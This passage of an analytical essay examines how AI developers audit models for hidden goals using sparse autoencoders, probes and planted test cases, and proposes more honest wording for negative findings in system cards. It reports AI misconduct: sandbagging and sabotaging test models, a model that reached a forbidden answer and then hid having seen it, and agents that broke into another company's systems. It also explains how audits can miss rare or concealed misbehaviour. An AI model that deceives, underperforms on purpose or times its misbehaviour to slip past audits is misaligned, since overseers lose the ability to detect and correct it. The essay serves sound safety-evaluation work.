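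Their explanation is that a model can refuse to answer a question about its secret without using the secret, so its activations may contain no sign of it at that moment. White-box tools did better on ordinary requests, where the model needed the secret to write its answer. A negative finding based on features may therefore be weak evidence if the auditor asked the model about its goals and examined its activations during the refusal.

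Black-box tools also miss things. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), five techniques found a narrow planted loyalty in 0% of attempts when the auditors didn't know whom the model was loyal to, and detection rose modestly once they did. With only 30 attempts for each combination of model and technique, the exact rates are very uncertain, but the techniques clearly failed without that knowledge, since no combination found the loyalty even once.

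*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026) reports that light training on a small fixed dataset can bring out a planted behaviour even if auditors don't know which prompt triggers it. The researchers have not yet compared this method with other auditing methods.

SAEs can do much better when researchers know where to look. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) covers two models with planted objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. The researchers subtracted the part of each activation explained by features shared with other models, then trained a new SAE for each objective on the remainder. The resulting features were on average 5.2 to 21.8 times as active on text that showed the objective as on control text, and suppressing them removed the behaviour completely.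 Because the researchers already had prompts that brought out each objective, the result shows that an SAE can represent such an objective but does not measure how often a blind search would find one.

### SAE features and simple probes

A simple probe usually works better than a sparse autoencoder (SAE) when auditors can name the concept in advance. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For the SAE version, they trained a classifier on the features that differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five ordinary methods applied directly to the activations.

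The researchers tested whether someone who already has the ordinary methods would gain anything by adding SAEs. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and then measured its performance on new examples. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE classifier for only 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly when SAEs were available. With poorer data, SAEs did best on some individual datasets but again did not help on average.

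In one of the harder tests, an SAE classifier had to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, and the researchers then translated the text. The SAE had a feature for mentions of living rooms, but the classifier also relied on less relevant features, including one for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature improved its performance on the translated text. This is mildly encouraging for auditors who read feature labels, but they would have to know which feature to keep.

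Dictionary size made little difference to these classifiers, which could combine up to 128 features, but it matters more to an auditor who relies on a single feature. Leask and colleagues tested the best single feature from GPT-2 SAEs of various sizes on eight datasets, and found that the effect of size on accuracy was complex and differed between datasets. An auditor therefore can't assume that a larger dictionary makes a named feature a better detector.

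*Position* (2025) attributes the weak results partly to the information an SAE loses, and argues that SAEs are better suited to discovering concepts nobody has named. If that is right, SAEs are reasonable tools for generating suspicions but poor ones for ruling out a particular suspicion, such as deception.

Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses with a false-positive rate of 1%, but these rates apply only to the kinds of deception in that test. In a blind test that Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, deception probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model but also raised false alarms on other models.

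The auditors in that test, who also used black-box methods, classified only one of five models correctly. They missed one that was sandbagging and wrongly flagged all three benign ones. When they were also allowed to train the models, they classified two correctly. Including benign models is an important strength of this design. AuditBench can't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a benign model, because all 56 of its models have a planted behaviour.

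### What a handful of planted cases can show

Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate detection rates. The same caution applies to the better results in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, where Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed in two benign models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a researcher who also works on the real audits correctly identified all five models within the two hours he was given.

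Three out of three looks like a sensitivity of 100%. But if the true sensitivity is s, the chance of finding all three is s³, which is still 2.5% when s is only 0.29. The standard 95% interval therefore runs from 29% to 100%. The next table applies the same calculation to other results, and shows what a clean audit would do to the reader's 10%. The last two rows are invented:

| Planted cases found | 95% interval for sensitivity | Remaining chance of a hidden goal |
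|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 29–100% | 0–7.3% |
| 7 of 10 | 35–93% | 0.8–6.7% |
| 8 of 8 | 63–100% | 0–3.9% |
| 72 of 72 | 95–100% | 0–0.6% |

The second row shows the result for an agent that Anthropic developed for its Claude 4 assessment. The agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. To show with the same confidence that sensitivity is at least 95%, auditors would need to find all of 72 planted cases. Testing two benign models gives even less information about false alarms, because an audit that wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still have a one in four chance of passing both.

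Repeating a search on the same cases improves the estimate of its success rate less than one might expect from the number of runs. Each tool in AuditBench had 896 runs, but these covered only 14 behaviours, and success depended heavily on which behaviour the agent was looking for. In the extreme case where the behaviour alone decided the outcome, a 58.0% success rate would be equivalent to finding about 8 of the 14 behaviours. The interval for the success rate on new behaviours would then run from about 29% to 82%.

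Treutlein and colleagues also found that the automated agent would have caught only one of the three saboteurs by itself. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but the evidence disappeared when it summarized thousands of them, so the whole search worked much worse than the note-taking stage. The researcher found the other two by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. The agent had a harder task than usual, because even the benign models behaved worse than the released Claude Sonnet 4.5.

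None of the ten denials quoted earlier from Anthropic's system cards includes a detection rate. The saboteur test supports a claim that the audits behind those cards would probably detect open sabotage. But the auditors in that test looked at what the models wrote and did, so the result doesn't show how often a ranking of SAE features or a set of verbalizer descriptions would reveal a hidden goal. To find that out, Anthropic would have to run the same kind of test on its white-box searches.

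### Whether planted problems resemble real ones

A planted objective may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. In an earlier version of their work, Cywiński and colleagues trained their secret-word model on a small dataset about little besides the word. This left such strong traces in the model's activations that white-box tools became "unrealistically effective". The team fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may have a similar problem, because they planted each behaviour with narrow training.

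Shenoy and colleagues measured a related effect for two of the AuditBench behaviours. When they planted a behaviour after training the adapter, the model described it in 22% of its answers for one behaviour and 26% for the other. When they planted it before, the rates were 8% and 10%. A problem present from early in a model's training might be similarly hard to elicit, because the auditors have no version of the model without it.

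Planted problems can also be harder to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, but a model that picked up a bad habit by accident might admit it when asked. Taylor and colleagues note that they trained their models directly to underperform, so the models could do it without reasoning about it in writing. A model that decided to underperform deliberately for its own reasons might reveal this in its written reasoning, although it might also adapt to the auditors' methods.

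It is therefore hard to tell whether a measured rate is too high or too low, and the error could differ between tools. Measuring is still worthwhile, but this uncertainty is a reason to plant problems in several ways and report the results separately. With the 51.3% that the AuditBench agent averaged on the easiest group of models, a clean audit would lower the reader's 10% estimate to 5.1%. A cautious reader can instead use the 22.2% from the hardest group, which would lower the estimate only to 8.0%.

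If planted problems are easier to find than real ones, a search that misses most of the planted ones will probably miss most of the real ones too, so a clean result from it deserves little weight. A search that finds most of the planted problems is harder to interpret, but readers can still adjust its measured sensitivity. Someone who suspects that real goals are only half as likely to be found as planted ones can reduce a measured sensitivity of 60% to 30% and conclude that a clean audit leaves a 7.2% chance of a hidden goal. Readers can't make this adjustment to "far from airtight", which could describe a sensitivity of 20% or 90%.

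## Wording that would state the search honestly

Chemists, clinical researchers, accountants and reviewers of medical literature have standard ways to report searches that found nothing. None of them prevents misreading, but each requires the writer to disclose something that system cards often leave out.

### How other fields report finding nothing

A laboratory that tests drinking water for lead doesn't report a concentration of zero. It reports "not detected" together with a detection limit. To set the limit, chemists take many readings of blank samples, which contain no lead. The readings scatter around zero with a standard deviation σ. If they follow a bell curve, and the scatter is the same at very low concentrations, the chemists can calculate two limits:

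decision limit = 1.645 σ

detection limit = 2 × 1.645 σ = 3.29 σ

The laboratory reports lead when a reading exceeds the decision limit, a level that only 5% of blanks exceed. The detection limit is the true concentration at which a reading exceeds the decision limit 95% of the time. If σ is 0.1 micrograms per litre, the decision limit is about 0.16 and the detection limit about 0.33. Many laboratories also add a known amount of lead to a real sample and check that they can recover it, since other substances in the water may interfere.

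People often read "not detected" as "none". Less obviously, some published detection limits are closer to decision limits, which are set to control false alarms. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, defines its "method detection limit" so that blanks rarely exceed it. A sample with a true concentration exactly at such a limit will read below it about half the time. The alarm threshold Anthropic used for Claude Mythos Preview is also a decision limit. It controls how often ordinary transcripts raise an alarm, but there is no matching figure for how strong a case of deception must be to usually raise one.

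In clinical research, the best-known warning is a one-page article by Altman and Bland (1995), *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*. They objected to calling a trial "negative" because it found no statistically significant difference between two treatments. In one of their examples, researchers comparing two treatments for bleeding from veins in the gullet calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled only 100. That gave them about a 5% chance of detecting the difference they had said would matter. They still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences of up to 20 percentage points.

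Researchers who report a confidence interval have to show how large an effect is still compatible with their data. Readers can still misread the interval if they check only whether it includes zero. A narrow interval around zero from a very large trial would be good evidence that the treatments hardly differ, although people sometimes quote the article's title as a slogan, as if a failed search could never count as evidence.

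Accountants use wording very close to "we found no evidence". After a full audit, they give an opinion that the accounts are fair. After a cheaper review, they give only "limited assurance", and write that nothing has come to their attention that makes them believe the accounts are materially wrong. International standards require them to summarize the work they did and to make clear that it was much less than a full audit. They don't have to estimate how often such a review would find a serious error. Many readers still take the statement to mean that the accounts are sound. Accounting researchers have long studied this gap between what auditors can verify and what readers expect, as Seth and Sankarapu mention.

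A systematic review is an attempt to find all the studies on a question. Reviewers who follow PRISMA, the usual reporting guideline, publish the full search terms for every database, the date of each search, and the number of records they kept or discarded at each stage, so another team can repeat the search or spot a missing term. Readers often misread "we found no trials of this treatment" as "this treatment doesn't work". They may also assume the search covered unpublished trials when it covered only databases of published ones.

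### What a white-box negative finding should include

A developer could combine these forms. The table lists ten items that a reader needs to judge a white-box negative finding.

| Item | What the developer should state |
|---|---|
| Concept | What the researchers looked for, and what would have counted as finding it |
| Snapshot | Which version of the model they examined, and how it differs from the released one |
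| Instrument | The tool, the layers, the dictionary size and the reconstruction error |
| Selection | How they chose which features to read, and how many they read |
| Data | The kinds of text, and the number of independent cases |
| Scoring | How they averaged activations, or what threshold they used |
| Other dictionaries | Whether the result was the same at other dictionary sizes |
| Detection rate | How many planted cases the same search found, out of how many |
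| Exclusions | Which layers, languages, situations and kinds of misbehaviour they did not examine |
| Conclusion | The strongest claim they make from this evidence |

Researchers should write down what would count as a finding before they look. Otherwise they can decide afterwards that an awkward feature is about something else. For example, the finding for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have been positive if Anthropic had counted the "Fake or suspicious content" feature as deception-related.

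For an activation verbalizer, the developer would report the length of the descriptions, the tokens they cover and the grader's rule instead of the dictionary size.

The detection rate is probably the most useful of the ten. A small dictionary, a poor label or a high threshold all tend to lower it, so it reflects even faults that nobody has thought to mention. The other items are still needed, because a rate measured on one snapshot or one kind of deception may not apply to another. A developer that has not measured the rate can write "detection rate not measured", which is brief and still informative.

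Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence doesn't justify inferring the claim from the result. They stress that a fragile claim may still be true. Most of the items in the table help others reproduce the check. The detection rate, the exclusions and the stated conclusion help readers judge whether the claim follows from the result.

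Anthropic already reports some behavioural tests in nearly this form. To test whether a model could misbehave so rarely that an audit would miss it, Anthropic told Mythos Preview to take a harmless action, such as using a variable called "foo", 1% of the time. Researchers drew 4,000 samples in each of five settings, so a model that followed the instruction would have taken the action about 40 times per setting.

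Mythos Preview never took it in three of the settings. It took it twice when the prompt contained a random identifier, and 18 times when the prompt suggested a way to make a random choice. A reader can see what the researchers were looking for, how many samples they drew and what would have counted as success. The other two settings also show that the test could detect the behaviour.

### The Sonnet 4.5 statement, rewritten

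The original sentence reported that an analysis of features changing over training had "surfaced no deception or secrecy-related features". This version uses only facts from Anthropic's card, with missing items in brackets:

> We compared an early post-training snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the final model, using one sparse autoencoder trained on the middle layer of a post-training snapshot [snapshot and dictionary size not given]. Its reconstruction error stayed stable on other snapshots [values not given]. On eight datasets [number of prompts in each not given], we averaged each feature's activation over tokens and ranked the features by how much the average had changed. A language model wrote most of the feature labels. Among the features that changed most [number read not given], we saw none related to deception or secrecy [criteria not given]. [Results at other dictionary sizes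 and the detection rate on planted deception are not given.] This analysis does not cover other layers, or features that were equally active in both snapshots. We conclude only that we saw no sign on these datasets that training had strengthened the model's representation of deception.

Eight items are missing. Anthropic could probably fill in five from its records: the snapshot, the dictionary size, the reconstruction error, the number of prompts and the number of features read. It could also write down what would have counted as deception-related, but it would be setting that rule after the search. Only the detection rate and the results at other dictionary sizes would need new experiments.

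The last sentence of the rewrite is much weaker than "no evidence that the model engages in sophisticated strategic deception". Anthropic could still make the broader statement, but should present it separately and list everything that supports it, including the steering experiments and the behavioural tests.

For a summary, one sentence is enough:

> Among the features whose activity changed most between an early snapshot and the final model, we saw none related to deception or secrecy, but we report no detection rate for this search.

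This has 32 words, the same as the sentence it would replace.

### The Mythos Preview statement, rewritten

The second example is the finding that "no concerning features were active" when the model wrote an overly broad database query. Again, the facts come from Anthropic's card:

> While debugging another problem, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview [version not given] wrote a query that was too broad and returned an answer we had told it not to read. We examined this one transcript, from an internal Claude Code session, using one sparse autoencoder trained on activations from about two thirds of the way through the layers of a post-training snapshot [dictionary size and reconstruction error on this version not given]. No concerning features were active when the model wrote the query [concerning features and activation threshold not given]. Features for cheating and for possessing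 privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared, so the dictionary did contain some relevant features. Features for rationalizing theft were active when the model later described its actions as unintentional. [Three other results are not given: the activation verbalizer's output during the query, the results at other dictionary sizes, and how often these features are active when a model writes such a query on purpose.] This analysis does not cover the final version. We conclude that an accident is more likely than a deliberate search.

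The oddest omission is the verbalizer's output for the query itself, since Anthropic quoted the verbalizer at several later points in the same episode. A description such as "fixing a debugging error" would have been evidence from a second tool that the query was an accident. If the output was unclear, readers would want to know that too.

The rewrite also puts the evidence for and against an accident together. In the card, the features for rationalizing theft appear only in the paragraph after the conclusion.

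A version for the summary could be:

> An early version of the model obtained a forbidden answer through an overly broad query, probably by accident, and then deliberately hid that it had seen the answer.

Unlike Anthropic's own summary, this one keeps a hedge, in the word "probably".

### Hedges that name a limit and hedges that don't

Both original statements contain hedges, but a hedge is useful only if it helps readers decide how much to trust the finding. A hedge that would still be true if the search had been ten times better contains almost no information about the search.

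"Far from airtight" does poorly on this test. So does the claim, in the same sentence of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 card, that absence of evidence "does not conclusively rule this hypothesis out". No search of a large model could conclusively rule out deception. The claim echoes the title of Altman and Bland's paper, but they recommended reporting an interval, and the card's sentence offers nothing similar.

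The same card has a better hedge in the list of open questions at the end of its alignment chapter, where Anthropic stated that its alignment evaluations had not included non-English conversations or image inputs. This tells readers which uses of the model the evaluations don't cover. It is also specific enough to check, unlike "far from airtight", and it turns out to be slightly inaccurate. One of the card's audit scenarios is set at a mine in the Democratic Republic of Congo and includes management emails in French. The model mentioned the mixture of languages as a sign that it was being tested. Anthropic may have meant only that the conversations were mainly in English.

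The Mythos Preview card contains an even more useful example. Anthropic was moderately confident that the model could not keep secrets well enough to evade detection during the alignment assessment. It gave three reasons for not being more confident:

- The tests did not closely match the tasks of interest.
- The secret was in the model's prompt, which may have made it unrealistically hard to keep.
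- The model might have underperformed on purpose, and the researchers had not fine-tuned it for these tasks.

Deliberate underperformance, or a test that was too hard, would make the model look worse at keeping secrets than it is, so readers can adjust their estimate of that ability upward.

A developer can also hedge by stating how large an effect the evidence rules out. Anthropic used 200 pairs of tasks to test how often Mythos Preview could secretly complete a harmful side task in a software environment. It concluded that the results were evidence against the model being very significantly stealthier than Claude Opus 4.6 when neither used extended thinking, but that the error bars were too large for a more precise conclusion. This is close to what Altman and Bland asked for, since it rules out a large difference and leaves a small one open.

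Words such as "suggesting" and "moderately" are useful because they indicate how confident the researchers are, but readers can't judge whether that confidence is justified unless the researchers also give their reasons.

### Objections to fuller disclosure

Including ten extra items for every finding need not make system cards, which already run to hundreds of pages, much longer. The rewritten Sonnet 4.5 statement is about 160 words long, and many of the items are the same for every analysis in a chapter, so they could be stated once. The Mythos Preview card has a page on recurring methods that already gives the layer and the kind of snapshot for the SAE. One more line there could give the dictionary size and reconstruction error for every SAE result that follows.

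**Trade secrets.** According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI went to court over a California law that requires AI companies to reveal their training data, arguing that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". This is a reasonable concern about training data, but none of the ten items requires a developer to publish its data or its model's weights. The size of an SAE's dictionary seems much less sensitive, and Anthropic has published it for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet. A developer that wants to keep an item secret can write "withheld" so that readers can see what is missing.

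It could also let an outsider check the details in private. In Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated auditors tried to detect lies by four open language models. Access to the models' internals helped, but nearly all of the benefit came from the first hidden layer the auditors could see. More access did not always help with kinds of lies that the auditors had not trained on. An outside auditor may therefore be able to check some white-box findings without seeing everything.

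But an outside check needs its own scope statement. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigation was limited to seven questions agreed in advance, that the researchers could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. A reader told only that outsiders had investigated would expect a much less restricted investigation.

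A more serious worry is that published details could teach a model what its developers watch for. System cards are public, so later models may well be trained on them, and attackers can read them. Developers should therefore probably not publish complete lists of monitored features, but they can state how many concepts are on the list and show the full list to an outside auditor. Detection rates for particular behaviours could also reveal which kinds of misbehaviour are easiest to hide, so a developer could publish a range for each broad group of behaviours and give the exact figures to the auditor.

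Publishing the number of cases carries a similar risk, because a model that knew an audit covered 2,000 transcripts could try to misbehave only once in 100,000. The test with the variable called "foo" is some reassurance, because Mythos Preview could not act at a low rate unless the researchers gave it a source of randomness or a method for making one. That result is from April 2026, though, and developers would have to repeat the test on newer models.

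Readers may skip a standard list of limitations as boilerplate, as many do with the standard paragraphs in an accountant's report. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) gives this objection some support. In its experiment, a small language model wrote reports on 60 passages of AI policy. In some conditions it also received evidence from inside another model, such as SAE feature labels, with caveats on each piece.

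As a control, Yoo gave the report-writing model internal evidence from a different passage. The model cited 96% of the available SAE entries, compared with 93% when the evidence came from the right passage. In 39 of the 60 control reports, reviewers found the conclusions largely correct but the evidence badly misused. Only 3 of those 39 reports warned that the evidence was weak.

The model was small and the task was reading policy, so human readers of system cards may do better. Still, the result suggests that attaching caveats to evidence is not enough and that technical detail could make a weak search look well supported. Developers can reduce the problem by putting the main limit in the same sentence as the finding, as in the one-sentence versions above. They should also prefer numbers that change from one search to the next, since readers have less reason to skip those. They could also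 copy Yoo's control by giving whoever reads the feature labels a list from an unrelated transcript and checking whether the conclusion changes.

The last objection is that heavy hedging can hide real reassurance. Anthropic concluded from several kinds of evidence that Sonnet 4.5 was very likely one of the most trustworthy models yet released, and that may well be right. If every piece of evidence comes with a long list of weaknesses, readers may wrongly dismiss the whole assessment as worthless.

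The best reply is to report how well the methods work together. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal. Three searches find nothing, each would find such a goal half the time, and none raises false alarms. If the searches miss goals independently, all three will miss one 12.5% of the time:

0.1 × 0.125 / (0.1 × 0.125 + 0.9) ≈ 1.4%

But if all three miss exactly the same goals, the second and third add nothing:

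0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 5.3%

A developer can find out which case is closer by running all three searches on the same planted problems and reporting the share that at least one search finds. If that share is high, the developer can defend a strong conclusion. Fuller disclosure can therefore justify more reassurance or less, depending on the evidence.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Public.Law's copy of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists its main duties. Developers of the most capable models must publish a transparency report with each new model, and a system card can serve as that report. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They don't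 have to describe their instruments or give detection rates. The Act encourages disclosures that match the industry's best practices but does not require them.

The most important rule for wording bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or how the developer manages that risk. Good-faith statements are exempt if they were reasonable under the circumstances. Developers may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but they must keep the full version for five years and, as far as they safely can, describe what kind of information they removed and why.

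Whether a white-box denial falls under the ban depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the full Act in a database of AI laws, the definition covers a model that evades its developer's control and materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A claim that a model has no hidden goals could easily be relevant to that risk, especially if the developer's risk report relies on it. A claim about which features appeared in a ranking is probably too narrow to be relevant by itself.

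A true sentence can still mislead, so the ban could cover a summary that omits an important limitation. But a developer that stated the limitation elsewhere in the same card would have a good argument that it acted reasonably. The Act leaves open whether to judge a summary by itself or together with the full document. The ban also gives cautious lawyers a reason to cut statements about risk, although the good-faith exemption should reduce that pressure.

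The exemption was a late addition. An analysis from the California Legislature lists it among the amendments to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is a small sum for a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

If a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, the developer must report this to the state within 15 days. No comparable rule specifies what a developer must include when it reports finding no such deception.

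Supporters and critics of the Act disagree about how much checking it makes possible. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the approach as trusting companies to disclose evidence while giving government bodies the power to verify it. It adds that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Seth and Sankarapu are more pessimistic, arguing that checking the Act's claims about catastrophic risk would take more access than independent verifiers currently have. They also write that the Act dropped an earlier bill's civil penalties, but the enacted law includes penalties.

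The European Union relies more on reports to a regulator. Its AI Act sets duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to meet them. Companies that sign the code's safety and security chapter give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, including its evaluations. Under the code, evaluations should be reproducible and have internal and external validity, meaning roughly that the result follows from the test and carries over to real use. An evaluator could hardly reproduce a search for features without knowing the layer, the dictionary and the selection rule, so the code implicitly supports several of the ten items.

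However, the full report goes to the regulator, and companies have to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Neither the code nor the California Act gives the public a right to the items missing from the two rewritten statements.

Ordinary consumer law may reach further. In November 2026, the California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI over the cyberattack on Hugging Face, alleging in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI's public assurances about monitoring and secure test environments were misleading. The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The court has not yet decided the case, which concerns statements about safeguards rather than a model's internals. But if the argument succeeds, developers may have to defend the wording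 of their other safety claims too, including statements that they found nothing.
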